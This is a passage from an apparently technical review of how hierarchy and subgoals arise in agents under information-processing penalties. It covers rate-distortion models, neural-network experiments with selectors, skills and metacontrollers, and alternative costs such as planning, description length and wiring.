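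For example, suppose an agent starts far out on the east or west side of a long hall and walks to an exit in the middle. An agent with no memory uses 1 bit at every step to check which side it is on. An agent that decides once to head east, and remembers this for two steps, uses 1 bit for those steps instead of 2.

Van Dijk and colleagues tested decisions of this kind in a small world with two rooms. The agent made an intermediate decision and kept it for two moves. The decision needed 0.62 bits, the first move another 0.97 and the second 0.36, which averages 0.974 bits per move. This is about 6% less than the 1.033 bits needed by an agent that decided each move afresh. Each of the three also needed less than 1.033 bits on its own. The researchers described their work on larger worlds as ongoing.

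In his thesis, van Dijk reported a similar result for the larger grid world and called it a "free lunch". At each step, the agent made a new intermediate decision with four possible values and remembered the previous one. When the first stage took in more than about 1 bit, both the average information per step and the load on each part were lower than for a single stage without memory.

He had doubts about the figures. When he made the largest load as small as possible, the average still appeared to be higher than for the single stage. At another point it was lower, but he said the difference was arguably not significant. Part of the problem is the baseline, because the calculation assumes that all cells are equally likely at the first step, and after a move they no longer are. The same policy therefore uses a different amount of information at the second step, even if the intermediate decision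 is empty. His algorithm also failed to find valid solutions for higher values of the trade-off parameter, and the curves were uneven near the end of the range. The formula above shows that a lasting decision can lower the total, but it remains uncertain whether it does so noticeably in this grid world.

### A memory with no set purpose

In the examples so far, the designer decides what the agent remembers. In the look-ahead experiment described earlier, where memory reduced the state information from 0.875 bits per step to 0.7 or 0.23, van Dijk let the agent choose its own memory state at each step.

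With two memory states, each came to stand for the next action. The agent also came to prefer the simpler of two equally good routes, where the correct action alternates at every step, and took it 78% of the time instead of half the time. It still needed some observation to know whether its next memory state should differ from the current one. With four memory states, the memory cycled repeatedly on the more complicated route, and a state could stand for the next two actions. The agent still needed some observation because one of the four states had two meanings. It developed something like a short plan, although it could see the whole state of its environment at every step and did not need a memory to perform well.

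None of these experiments includes a penalty on memory. If the penalty were based on capacity, a two-state memory would count as 1 bit and a four-state memory as 2 bits. The two-state memory saves 0.175 bits of observation per step, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for holding a bit for one step is less than 17.5% of the penalty for observing one. The four-state memory saves 0.645 bits per step, so its threshold is about 32%. It saves more per bit of capacity because it can capture both patterns.

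### A percept that serves the action

Genewein and colleagues examined two ways of connecting a first stage to a second. In their serial hierarchy, the second stage does not see the state at all. It receives only the first stage's output, which they call a percept, as when an animal has to act on what its senses tell it. With O for the percept, the agent has to

maximise E[U(W,A)] − I(W;O)/β₁ − I(O;A)/β₂

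The parameters β₁ and β₂ set how cheap information is in each stage. The best solution has the familiar form at both stages:

p(o|w) = p(o) exp[β₁ F(w,o)] / Z(w)

p(a|o) = p(a) exp[β₂ Σ p(w|o) U(w,a)] / Z(o)

The second stage works out which states are likely given the percept and adapts its default to their average utility. The quantity F(w,o) takes the place of a utility for the first stage. It is the utility the second stage can expect if percept o occurs in state w, minus the second stage's cost of acting on that percept:

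F(w,o) = Σ p(a|o) U(w,a) − KL( p(a|o) ‖ p(a) )/β₂

A good percept is therefore one that the second stage can use, even if it doesn't describe the state as faithfully as possible.

They illustrated this with a predator that meets animals of nine sizes: three sizes of insect, three of rodent and, largest of all, three of cat, which may eat the predator. It can ambush an animal, sneak up on it, flee, or hunt in some more specialised ways. When using information carried only a small penalty at both stages, the best percepts distinguished the three sizes of insect but grouped all rodents together and all cats together. Fleeing is the right response to every cat, so its exact size does not matter. If the nine sizes are equally likely, these five categories contain 2.1 bits, compared with 3.2 for the exact size.

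For comparison, Genewein and colleagues gave another predator a sense of size with random errors, which they adjusted so that its percepts contained just as much information. This predator's expected utility was lower because some of that information was about differences that did not affect what it should do.

When the second stage could process less information, the percepts only separated predators from prey. The result was much the same when the first stage was the more limited one. An agent that can't process enough information to vary its hunting method has no use for telling insects from rodents, and an agent with poor senses does best to concentrate on telling predators from prey, because its survival depends on it. So the categories an agent uses do not show which of its stages is short of information.

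The serial hierarchy doesn't give an agent a reason to have two stages. Everything that the action reflects about the state has to pass through both of them, so neither I(W;O) nor I(O;A) can be smaller than I(W;A). The cost is therefore at least

(1/β₁ + 1/β₂) · I(W;A)

In the first simulation, β₁ was 8 and β₂ was 10 bits per unit of utility. The model therefore subtracted at least 0.225 units of utility for each bit that reached the action, while a single stage would have subtracted 0.125 with β₁ or 0.1 with β₂. An agent that could connect its actions directly to the state would do better without the percept. The model describes what a percept should contain if an agent has to have one.

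### A first stage that chooses the default

In the parallel hierarchy of Genewein and colleagues, the second stage sees the state for itself, and the first stage chooses the default behaviour from which it starts. The agent has to

maximise E[U(W,A)] − I(W;O)/β₁ − I(W;A|O)/β₃

The second stage then follows the policy

p(a|w,o) = p(a|o) exp[β₃ U(w,a)] / Z(w,o)

Each value of O has its own default p(a|o), which is the agent's average behavior after making that intermediate decision. A narrow default leaves the second stage with less to work out. The first stage has the same form as in the serial hierarchy, but F is now the utility the second stage can achieve starting from p(a|o), minus the penalty for departing from it.

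It is essential that O selects the default. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, also consider a second stage that receives both O and the state but always starts from the same default. They find this equivalent to deciding in one stage, because O adds no information to a stage that already receives the state.

Genewein and colleagues used a medical example with three diseases, one of the heart and two of the lungs, each of which comes in two types. An automated system assigns each patient to one of three specialists, who can then take further measurements. There is a specific treatment for each type and a less effective general treatment for each disease. Information was so expensive that the whole system could not identify every type. The best division of labour depended on how common the diseases were:

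| Frequency | Automated system distinguishes | Specialist distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| All types equally common | Heart disease, lung disease A, lung disease B | The two types of heart disease |
| Heart disease more common | Heart type 1, heart type 2, lung disease in general | Lung disease A and lung disease B |

When all disease types were equally common, the specialists used their measurements on heart patients, because the general treatment for the heart was less effective than those for the lungs. When heart disease became more common, the automated system distinguished its two types instead. The division of work between the stages therefore depended on how common each disease was, even with the same possible diseases and treatments. Genewein and colleagues had fixed the number of first diagnoses at three, so the simulation determined which categories the system used but not how many.

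The objective for the parallel hierarchy is the linear case, with weights c₁ = 1/β₁ and c₂ = 1/β₃ on the information each stage uses. By the earlier result, all the work should move to the stage with the smaller weight unless something prevents it, and Genewein and colleagues came to the same conclusion. In their model, using both stages is worthwhile only if c₁ < c₂ and O has too few values for the first stage to do everything. When they allowed six first diagnoses instead of three, the automated system left no work for the specialists.

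In another version of the example, a hierarchy helps even though each stage can process only a limited amount of information. Choosing the right treatment for each of the six types requires log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A single stage with β at 10 bits per unit of utility could do this, with about 0.26 units deducted for processing. Genewein and colleagues then supposed that more efficient components were available, with β at about 15, but that none could process more than 1.58 bits. Two of these could share the task, with 1.58 bits in the first stage and 1 bit in the second. They achieved the same utility before the deduction, which fell to about 0.17 units.

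This saving comes entirely from the assumption that small components use fewer resources per bit. If every component used the same amount per bit, the hierarchy would need as many resources as one large component to process the same 2.6 bits. Genewein and colleagues argue that hardware that processes information efficiently is often expensive to build, so an agent is likely to have little of it. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about hardware that doesn't follow from the scarcity of information alone.

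The result on linear prices also provides a check on the simulations. The researchers alternated between the equations until the probabilities stopped changing, but had no proof that this leads to the best solution. When the second stage had a slightly lower price than the first, the procedure sometimes settled on a solution that used both stages, even though the best solution would have left the first stage unused. An apparent division of labour can therefore result from the algorithm failing to find the best solution.

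They also suggest penalizing I(O;A), which measures how much the defaults differ from one another, instead of limiting the number of intermediate values. This penalty, s per bit, could represent the effort of loading a different set of instructions. If the policy always takes the same action in the same state, a bit supplied through the first stage then carries a total penalty of at least c₁ + s, and a bit supplied directly by the second carries c₂. The agent again does best to use only the route with the lower penalty. Adding s can therefore change which stage supplies the information, but it gives the agent no reason to use both. This argument doesn't settle the case where the policy is partly random.

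### Comparing larger arrangements

Gottwald and Braun extended the approach to systems with more stages and several decision-making units in each. A unit may receive information as input, and other units may select which default it starts from. The general objective is

maximise E[U(W,A)] − Σ I(inputs of k; output of k | selectors of k)/βₖ

where the sum runs over the stages k. In their comparisons, each unit also has its own cap on how much information it can process on average. Units that only select others act as coordinators, and those that choose the final action act as workers.

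They measured a unit's specialisation by how narrow its default is:

specialisation = 1 − H(default) / log(number of possible choices)

Specialisation is 0 for a unit that starts with all choices equally likely and 1 for a unit that always makes the same choice. A call-centre worker whose default is split equally among four of 24 possible answers has a specialisation of 0.56.

The call centre is their own example. There are 24 kinds of call on three topics. Each topic has two subtopics, with four kinds of call in each. The best answer to a call has a utility of 1, other answers from the same subtopic 0.85, and other answers from the same topic 0.7. All remaining answers are worth nothing. If all calls are equally likely, a simple calculation shows how much each distinction contributes:

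| What the call centre knows | Information (bits) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.26 |
| Topic | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Topic and subtopic | 2.58 | 0.89 |
| Exact call | 4.58 | 1.00 |

The topic is by far the most valuable distinction, so a good arrangement needs a first stage that can identify it. Gottwald and Braun allowed ten units and capped the first at 1.6 bits and the others at 0.1 bits each. A strict hierarchy did well. The first unit separated calls by topic and sent them to three coordinators, which sorted them by subtopic and passed them on to six workers, each specialised in the four answers of one subtopic.

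They then reduced the first unit's cap to 1 bit and raised the second's to 0.5 bits. A different arrangement now did better, with two units examining each call independently and together selecting one of eight workers. Reliably separating three topics takes 1.58 bits, so a single unit with 1 bit can't do it, but two units with 1.5 bits between them come close.

Two arrangements with a choke point did much worse than the hierarchy. In one, only one unit heard the customer, and the others had to rely on its summary. In the other, eight units heard the customer, but one unit had to choose among all 24 answers from what they passed on. Both are versions of the serial hierarchy, in which information cannot bypass a weak stage.

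Hierarchies also differed in how well they coped with a poor first decision. In a rigid version, each coordinator could pass calls only to its own two workers, while in a flexible version it could choose any of the six. When the first unit was capped at 0.4 bits and each coordinator at 2.6 bits, the flexible version made no use of the first unit, and the coordinators sorted the calls. In the rigid version, the coordinators could not correct the first unit's mistakes, however capable they were.

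Gottwald and Braun then compared arrangements of up to three stages and ten units across several kinds of utility function and many combinations of caps. Systems with specialised workers at the bottom and coordinators above them generally performed best. The algorithm may stop at a local optimum, so the score of any one arrangement may be too low. Averaging over many cases makes the pattern more credible.

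Each arrangement in the comparison has ten units available, but not every arrangement can use all ten. A single-stage system uses one, and a two-stage serial system uses two. In the three-level call centre, three units work on each call while the other seven wait. The hierarchy can therefore apply more information to each call than a single unit can, and it has many ready-made defaults to choose from. The model does not count the resources needed to keep units waiting or to store their defaults. If it did, a hierarchy would have to save enough on each decision to offset the resources its idle specialists use, and a smaller or flatter system could do better when decisions are rare.

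## Hierarchy learned by neural networks under an information penalty

The hierarchies in the last section came from equations in which the utility of every action in every state is already known. An agent that has to learn starts without this knowledge. Neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers that are gradually adjusted in training, can learn from rewards or recorded examples, but they aren't guaranteed to find the solution the equations describe. Several groups have trained networks under an information penalty to see whether they divide tasks in a similar way. Their results are informative only if one separates the structure that came from training from the structure that the designers built into the network or the tasks.

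### Experts that share a task

Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems*, turned the parallel hierarchy of Genewein and colleagues into a learning method. A selector chooses one of several experts based on the state, and that expert chooses the action. The objective is still expected utility minus I(W;O)/β₁ and I(W;A|O)/β₂, but O is now the choice of expert.

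The selector is a neural network. The experts are linear, so each can output only a weighted sum of its inputs. Each expert's default is a running average of its own behaviour. The selector counts an expert's penalty against its reward, so it learns to send each state to an expert that needs little adjustment there.

In one task, the system had to hold a simulated machine at position zero, but the same push moved the machine in opposite directions on the two sides of zero. The best controller multiplies the position by 11.05 on one side and by −11.05 on the other. Two experts learned multipliers of 9.99 and −9.71, and the selector used them 55% and 45% of the time. Its choice carried about 0.85 bits of information about the position. A 55/45 split allows at most 0.99 bits, so the choice was still slightly random.

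In another task, the system had to swing up a double pendulum and balance it. It had five experts but needed only three, whose defaults were to push left, do nothing and push right; the other two overlapped with these. The information in the selector's choice rose to about 1.5 bits, close to the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three equally common experts. The system eventually performed as well as a standard learning method with a larger, non-linear network.

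The designers supplied the selector, the maximum number of experts and the restriction to linear responses. Training determined which states each expert handled and how many experts the pendulum needed. But the information penalty may not have caused this division. No single linear controller can hold the machine at zero from both sides, with or without a penalty on information. Mixture-of-experts models, which date from 1991, trained a selector and several experts to divide up a problem without an information penalty. Hihn and colleagues removed the selector's penalty in their classification and regression tasks, but they report no run without the experts' penalty.

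The strength of that penalty is also unclear. They set β₂ to 0.001, which in the formula deducts 1,000 units of utility for each unit of information. Hihn and colleagues' slides show the experts in the machine task using more than 4 bits per step. That would deduct thousands of units per step, although the control cost of a 64-step episode was only about 1,000. A system under such a penalty would do better to stop controlling the machine. The program may have multiplied by β₂ where the formula divides by it, in which case the penalty was very weak.

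*Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems* (Hihn and Braun, 2020) later extended the method to other kinds of learning. In all this work, the decision has two stages from the start, and the selector makes a new choice at each step.

### Skills as a short code

Another approach is to learn skills that last several steps. In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 2,000 recordings of an agent picking up three objects in a given order on a 10 by 10 grid. The network had to cut each recording into stretches and label each stretch with a skill O, so that the skills reproduced the agent's actions. The recordings did not mark the boundaries between stretches.

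Accuracy alone cannot settle where to cut. A network can reproduce a recording perfectly with a new skill at every step, or with one skill for the whole recording. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the number of bits it takes to send the list of skills to someone who already knows what each skill does:

code length = average number of skills per recording × H(O)

They compared this with the same network trained for accuracy alone. Precision is the share of the network's cuts that fall between two pick-ups, and recall is the share of the real boundaries that it finds:

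| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy alone, skills last at least three steps | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy and code length, skills last at least three steps | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The first network cut almost everywhere. The last one learned skills that each consisted of going to an object and picking it up. When a new task required five objects and gave a reward only at the end, only the agent with these skills achieved high returns.

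This study has the section's clearest comparison of results with and without the penalty, because its second and third networks differ in little besides the code length. The architecture already included variables for skills and boundaries, but without the penalty these variables did not pick out the objects. The researchers trained each version three times and kept the best run, judged by code length for the last network and by accuracy for the others.

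However, the code length explains only why the skills are not shorter. Suppose that a recording lasts 20 steps, that all five actions are equally common, and that the three objects are always different and come from ten equally common kinds:

| Division of the recording | Skills needed | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One skill per action | 5 | 46.4 |
| One skill per object | 10 | 9.97 |
| One skill for the whole recording | 720 | 9.49 |

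The shortest code has a separate skill for each of the 720 possible sequences of objects. The method doesn't reach this solution because the researchers limit the number of skills in advance and because 720 skills are difficult to learn from 2,000 recordings. A complete measure would also include the bits needed to describe the skills, and 720 skills take far more bits to describe than ten. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave these bits out.

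### A controller inside a pretrained network

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google looked for lasting skills inside a network that had already learned to predict behaviour. They first trained a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a sequence, as a language model predicts the next piece of text. The sequences were recordings of agents that visited coloured cells in a certain order, with one set from a 7 by 7 grid world and the other from a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the goals.

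Working out where an agent is going helps to predict its next move. To test whether the grid-world network did this, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to read the agent's current subgoal from the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The classifier's accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% near the middle, compared with 25% for guessing. Perfect accuracy is impossible because an agent's first few moves are often consistent with several subgoals.

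They then froze this network, so that its numbers could no longer change, and added a second network that adjusts the activations in the middle layer. They call it a metacontroller. At each step it proposes a new code õ, and a gate k between 0 and 1 determines how far the new code replaces the current one:

oₜ = kₜ õₜ + (1 − kₜ) oₜ₋₁

The code o determines the adjustment. The metacontroller keeps its previous code when k is near 0 and switches to the new one when k is near 1, so o is an intermediate decision that can last for any number of steps.

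The metacontroller has to

minimise Σ [ −log p(aₜ | past, oₜ) + KL( qₜ ‖ p₀ )/β ]

The first term measures how badly the combined network predicts the agent's actions. In the second term, qₜ is the distribution from which the metacontroller draws its proposal, and p₀ is a fixed default, a standard normal distribution. During training the metacontroller sees the whole recording, including what the agent does later, and the penalty limits how much of this it can pass on through the code. Earlier deep-learning agents such as InfoBot trained with a penalty on the goal information in their actions rather than on the information in a code.

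The gate changes what the penalty encourages. While the gate is closed, the proposals have no effect, so the metacontroller can draw them from the default without any penalty. It needs to depart from the default only when it switches, so making a lasting decision reduces the total penalty, as described in the previous section. This is possible here only because the designers built in a way to hold a code.

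### Where the switches fall

After training, the gate was nearly always either open or closed, and it opened when the agent moved on to a new subgoal. The objective did not specify how often the gate should open. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the match between gate openings and subgoal changes as essentially perfect, and show three example recordings from each environment.

In the grid world, the metacontroller's switches follow pairs of colours rather than every colour the agent reaches. The eight colours form four pairs, and the agent always visits the two colours of a pair in the same order. Each training task consists of three pairs, and the researchers count a whole pair as one subgoal. The first colour of a pair resembles the brass key in the earlier example, because the agent has to step on it but needs no new goal information there, so the switches come at information transitions.

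To test whether a code stands for a particular subgoal, the researchers recorded which codes were active when the robot reached a certain colour, then made the robot use one of those codes in a different layout. Forcing a code for blue at step 30 raised the robot's success at reaching blue from 23% to 36%. In a sequence that never occurred in training, a forced code raised success from 10% to 24%. The codes influence where the robot goes, but most attempts still failed. The researchers note that the codes came from noisy sampling in other layouts.

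The codes were far more useful for learning. The test task in the grid world required six pairs in a row and gave a reward only if the agent completed all of them. None of the steps from one pair to the next appears in the list of training tasks. The pretrained network by itself completed such tasks only about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no rewards to learn from. Kobayashi and colleagues instead let the learner choose a new code each time the gate opened. It had only a handful of choices to make in each attempt, and reached a high success rate.

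### One message or several

When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the sequence model and the metacontroller together, the subgoals disappeared. For most penalty weights, the gate opened once at the beginning and then stayed closed. Learning from these codes left the success rate on the test task close to zero. They conclude that pretraining builds a representation that fits the subgoals, and that discovering them requires freezing the network.

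The penalty itself may explain this. The grid world has 16 training tasks. If they are equally common, a single code for the whole task needs 4 bits. The four pairs are then also equally common, so three separate codes need 2 bits each, or 6 bits in total. Two of these bits are redundant, because only two others can follow any pair, and 1 bit would be enough to choose between them. But the metacontroller cannot save these two bits, because the default p₀ does not depend on the previous code.

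An information penalty therefore favours one message at the start, provided the network can carry out a whole task from a single code. In joint training, the sequence model can learn to do so. A frozen model was not trained with such codes, and while the metacontroller holds a code, it can influence the model only through a fixed linear adjustment. The metacontroller probably has to send a new code for each of the three subgoals because one adjustment cannot steer the frozen model through all of them. If this is right, the single early switch minimises the objective better than a new code for each subgoal would. The same would happen to Jiang and colleagues' skills if nothing limited their number.

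Another difference between the two environments helps separate the effects of pretraining and freezing. In the grid world, joint training started from a random network. For the robot, it started from the pretrained network, and the structure was still lost. So learning about subgoals beforehand isn't enough to preserve the structure, and the network must also be frozen afterwards.

### Varying the penalty

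Kobayashi and colleagues tried seven penalty weights 1/β, from 0 to 1, and checked by hand whether each resulting pattern of switches matched the subgoals. With the frozen network, a range of weights produced matching switches. They explain this with a plot of prediction error against the information in the codes. Prediction improves abruptly once the codes contain just enough information to mark each subgoal, which creates a corner in the curve. Many penalty weights have their best solution at that corner. Similarly, the system in Genewein and colleagues' simulated shop kept the same set of recommendations over wide ranges of β.

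This sweep shows that the right switches do not depend on one finely tuned weight. For the curves, however, the researchers picked one pretrained model at random, because curves from different models would have blurred each other. In the reinforcement learning experiments, they chose the penalty weight that gave the best results on the test task. An agent that had to set its own penalty would not have those results to guide it.

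The most direct test of whether the penalty produces the switches would be to remove it. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favors holding a code over sending a new one at every step. If the switches still matched the subgoals, the gate or the training procedure would have to be responsible. Kobayashi and colleagues included zero among the weights they tried, but they do not discuss its result separately. They call the penalty instrumental in producing the switches based on the sweep as a whole.

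They forced the gate open at every step so that it could not hold a code. The resulting agent also started with a fairly high success rate on the test task, but it did not improve with training. Holding a code for several steps is thus important for learning from rare rewards. However, this experiment tests a part the designers built in, and it leaves the penalty in place.

The metacontroller was worse at compressing the agents' behaviour into codes when their moves were further from optimal. The researchers therefore trained it on cleaner recordings than they used for the sequence model, which coped well with random moves. An information penalty may be less effective at finding subgoals in ordinary human behaviour, which includes many detours and mistakes.

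### When the penalty leaves nothing

Too strong a penalty can remove the information altogether. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) re-examined Action Chunking Transformers, robot controllers that learn from human demonstrations. During training, a compressed variable gives the controller information about the demonstration it has to reproduce, and this information is subject to the same kind of penalty as in the metacontroller. In a task where the robot passes a cube from one arm to the other, the controller made practically no use of the variable at the usual penalty weight of 10. This was true after 50 training steps and still true after 100,000.

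Much lower weights made little difference. Even at the lowest tested, the variable contained at most 0.0021 nats on average, or about 0.003 bits. The variable noticeably helped to reproduce the demonstrations only when the researchers removed the penalty. That result shows that their measurements could detect such a benefit. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting. The controller ignores the variable when operating the robot, so it would be easy to overlook that the variable contains almost no information.

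For a task whose subgoals are as distinct as the coloured cells, a few bits improve prediction a great deal, which outweighs the penalty for sending them. Where demonstrations differ only in small ways, the same kind of penalty can make it best to send nothing. Whether a network develops intermediate decisions therefore depends on both the size of the penalty and how much those decisions improve its predictions.

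Designers often take extra steps to keep such variables in use. *Latent Memory Palace* (2026) describes a robot controller that produces a variable-length chain of internal symbols before it acts. Training rewards symbols that help to reconstruct the right action and penalises their departure from a default. The symbols get their content from training, but the method needs additional stabilising techniques to keep them from becoming uninformative and to balance the reward and the penalty.

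A comparison from language models suggests that the penalty can also matter very little. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests a language model that plans in internal codes instead of words. Removing the penalty, together with the random variation in the codes that it regulates, lowered accuracy by 0.5% on average, while removing the reinforcement learning stage lowered it by 1.9%. Because the first change removed two things, it does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Accuracy is also a poor measure of organisation, since a model could solve the same problems with or without planning in stages.

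### Structure from the data and the task

Other recent work finds useful levels of decision without testing an information penalty. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) describes a robot controller that learns from videos and has one level for skills and one for individual actions. A single-level controller also benefited from the videos, but it still performed worse than the two-level one. The two-level controller performed much worse when it trained only on its target tasks, without the large collection of videos, so its architecture was not enough by itself. As in the Google study, a good division into skills depended on what the network had already learned from a large amount of behaviour.

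The division may also reflect the task more than the agent. *Topological Necessities* (2026) identifies gates that serve as subgoals from recordings of a point moving through a maze. The same gates, without retraining, then guided a simulated humanoid robot through mazes with an overall score of 96.1%, or 95.1% with a different type of low-level controller. The paper presents this as evidence that the gates depend on the task and not on any particular body.

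That result is compatible with van Dijk's account, in which information transitions depend on the layout and the goal distribution. Two agents with different bodies but the same maze and goals may need new goal information in the same places. But the result also means that one can find these places from the maze's layout without limiting an agent's information. A network that develops the same subgoals under an information penalty may just have learned a regularity that many other training methods would also find.

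Subgoals can also help for reasons other than limited information. In *S3* (2026), a manager sets subgoals for a worker and receives extra reward for subgoals with predictable outcomes. This helps most near bottleneck states and irreversible steps, where a small error by the worker can ruin the whole attempt. The manager has reason to choose subgoals carefully there even if it can process unlimited information.

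In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent decides before every action whether to keep or change its subgoal, which it writes as text. This decision corresponds to the gate in the Google study, although the designers fixed the two levels and the form of the subgoals in advance. The agent learns when to change its subgoal and what the new one should be, but it would have subgoals even without an information penalty.

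## Other costs that produce hierarchy, and experiments with people

The penalties in the last few sections apply to information that an agent uses while it acts. Dividing a task into parts can also reduce the planning, storage, learning time or wiring that an agent needs. The information penalty applies at every step, while planning takes computation whenever the agent needs a new plan, and the agent stores or learns a behaviour once. A connection in its brain or network takes up resources for as long as the connection exists, even if the agent never uses it.

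A behaviour can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose an agent has four moves to choose from and always carries out the same irregular sequence of 100 moves. Writing the sequence down takes about 200 bits, but the agent uses no goal information because it does the same thing whatever its goal is. Now suppose the agent's goal is to copy a sequence of 100 moves that is different each time. The instruction to copy is very short, but the agent uses 2 bits of goal information at every step.

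### The cost of planning

Someone who leaves work to post a letter may find it easier to head for a familiar café first and plan the rest of the route from there. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, use this example to introduce a theory in which people choose subgoals that shorten the search for a route. Let M be the set of subgoals an agent can use. The value of being in state w with goal g is then

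V(w,g) = max { V(m,g) − E[route length + search time from w to m] }

The maximum runs over all subgoals m in M and the goal itself, and V(g,g) is zero. The search time is the number of steps a planning algorithm takes to find the route, and each counts as much as a step of travel. The best set of subgoals gives the highest average value over all the journeys the agent may have to make.

Planning a route through a halfway stop can reduce search. Breadth-first search looks at all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. On a large open grid, it looks at up to 221 cells to find a goal ten steps away. If the agent first plans a path to a cell halfway along a shortest route and then plans the rest, each search covers up to 61 cells, or 122 in total, and the full route is the same length.

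The saving depends on how the agent searches. Correa and colleagues also used iterative deepening, which tries all routes up to a certain length, then starts again with a higher limit. It revisits states many times but only has to remember the current route. Adding a stop halfway across a grid reduced the search for both methods, but increased it for an agent that wanders at random until it reaches the goal, because such an agent often gets there without passing through the halfway cell.

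The formula alone doesn't limit how many subgoals an agent should have. Adding a subgoal to M can never lower the value, because the agent can ignore it and the model deducts nothing for choosing among subgoals, so the best set would contain every state. Correa and colleagues avoid this in their comparisons by scoring each state as if it were the only subgoal. They also note that searching exhaustively for the best subgoals takes more computation than solving the task, so an agent needs a way to learn or estimate which subgoals are good.

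### Description length and the time to learn

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, looked for the hierarchy that makes it easiest to discover good behaviour in new tasks. They gave an agent a set of subtasks, which are options that each end at one particular state. They then calculated what proportion of all the policies open to this agent would produce the shortest routes for every task. The best hierarchy makes this proportion as high as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns the proportion into a number of bits:

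description length = Σ log₂(d + k) + Σ log₂ d

The first sum covers the choices the agent must specify for each task, and the second covers the choices within subtasks. In each state, d is the number of moves available and k is the number of subtasks the agent could start there. The choices within a subtask count only once, no matter how many tasks use it.

For example, suppose 20 tasks share a stretch of five states with three possible moves in each. Describing the moves separately for every task takes 20 × 5 × log₂ 3, or 158 bits. If the stretch becomes a subtask, describing it once takes 7.9 bits and each task needs 2 bits to select it, so the total falls to 48. With only one task, the subtask would increase the description from 7.9 bits to 9.9. Subtasks therefore save bits only when they are reused, and a subtask that few tasks can use does harm because it adds another option in every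 state where it can start.

The same measure applies to learning. An agent that picks policies at random needs more attempts when a smaller proportion of the policies work, and each additional bit of description doubles the expected number of attempts. Solway and colleagues proved that their best hierarchy also minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts needed to find the right policy for a task or subtask. In a world of four rooms, the best hierarchy divides the world at the doorways. The expected number of attempts was 685 for this division and almost 66,000 for the worst of the four divisions they compared.

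Real learners don't guess whole policies at random, so they also simulated agents that used reinforcement learning. An agent given subtasks for reaching the doorways learned the way to a new goal much faster than an agent without subtasks. An agent given subtasks for reaching corners learned much more slowly than either.

The method sometimes also singled out one cell near the centre of a room. Solway and colleagues noticed that such cells resemble van Dijk and Polani's information transitions, but attributed them to shortest routes that happened to channel the agent through a few cells. To avoid this, they chose the routes whose traffic most closely matched betweenness, which measures how many shortest routes run through a place. But van Dijk's maps of preferred paths showed that an agent that saves information does channel its traffic. Solway and colleagues may therefore have removed an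 effect that an information penalty would produce. Their choice of routes also makes it less surprising that their subgoals agree with betweenness.

Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2015) also start from description length. According to Archer and colleagues, they propose that a planner selects intermediate goals to minimise Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* (2016) applies a related model with subgoals to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The model reproduces both people's sensitivity to the puzzle's structure and the difficulty some patients have with counterintuitive moves.

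### The cost of connections

Hierarchy can also develop in the wiring of a network. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) simulated the evolution of networks with and without a cost for each connection. With the cost, selection favoured networks that performed well and had few connections. These networks evolved to be modular and hierarchical, with modules made up of smaller modules. Networks that evolved without the cost did not become hierarchical, even when the task had a hierarchical structure.

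This comparison shows what happens without the cost, which was not shown for the penalty in the Google metacontroller. However, the hierarchy here consists of nested modules, and a network with that structure can still choose each action in a single step, without subgoals or intermediate decisions. The number of connections is also a poor measure of the amount of information, since one connection may carry many bits and another none.

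### Where the accounts agree and where they part

In one experiment, Solway and colleagues used a graph of ten states in two groups of five. Every state has three neighbours, and a single link joins the groups. The two states at the ends of this link are bottleneck states, and Correa and colleagues found that four models select them as subgoals: the planning model with iterative deepening, betweenness, Solway's description length, and a model that Momchil Tomov and colleagues published in 2020, which looks for groups with many links inside and few between them.

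One can add new goal information to this comparison. Suppose that an agent has just crossed from one group to the other, that its goal is equally likely to be any of the five states there, and that stopping counts as an action. The table gives the values for each kind of state in the group it enters. If several shortest routes join two states, each counts as a fraction:

| State | Shortest routes through it | Average distance to the other nine states | New goal information per arrival (bits) | New goal information per crossing (bits) |
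|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the link | 20.3 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Next to the state at the link (two states) | 6 | 2.3 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Farthest from the link (two states) | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |

The last column weights each state by the share of crossings that pass through it, which is 100% for the bottleneck state at the link and 40% for each of the states next to it. With this weighting, new goal information is also highest at the bottleneck. Per visit, though, it is higher one step later, because the choice at the link leaves part of the goal undetermined. The information account therefore agrees with the others only when states are weighted by how often they are visited, even in a graph that seems well suited to producing agreement.

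If an agent has a single journey to make on an open grid, only the cost of planning gives it a subgoal. An agent that has to search for its route can save effort with a stop halfway, as in the example with 221 cells. It has no information transitions because it has only one goal. A subtask would only lengthen the description, since no other task could reuse it, and there is no later task that it could help the agent to learn.

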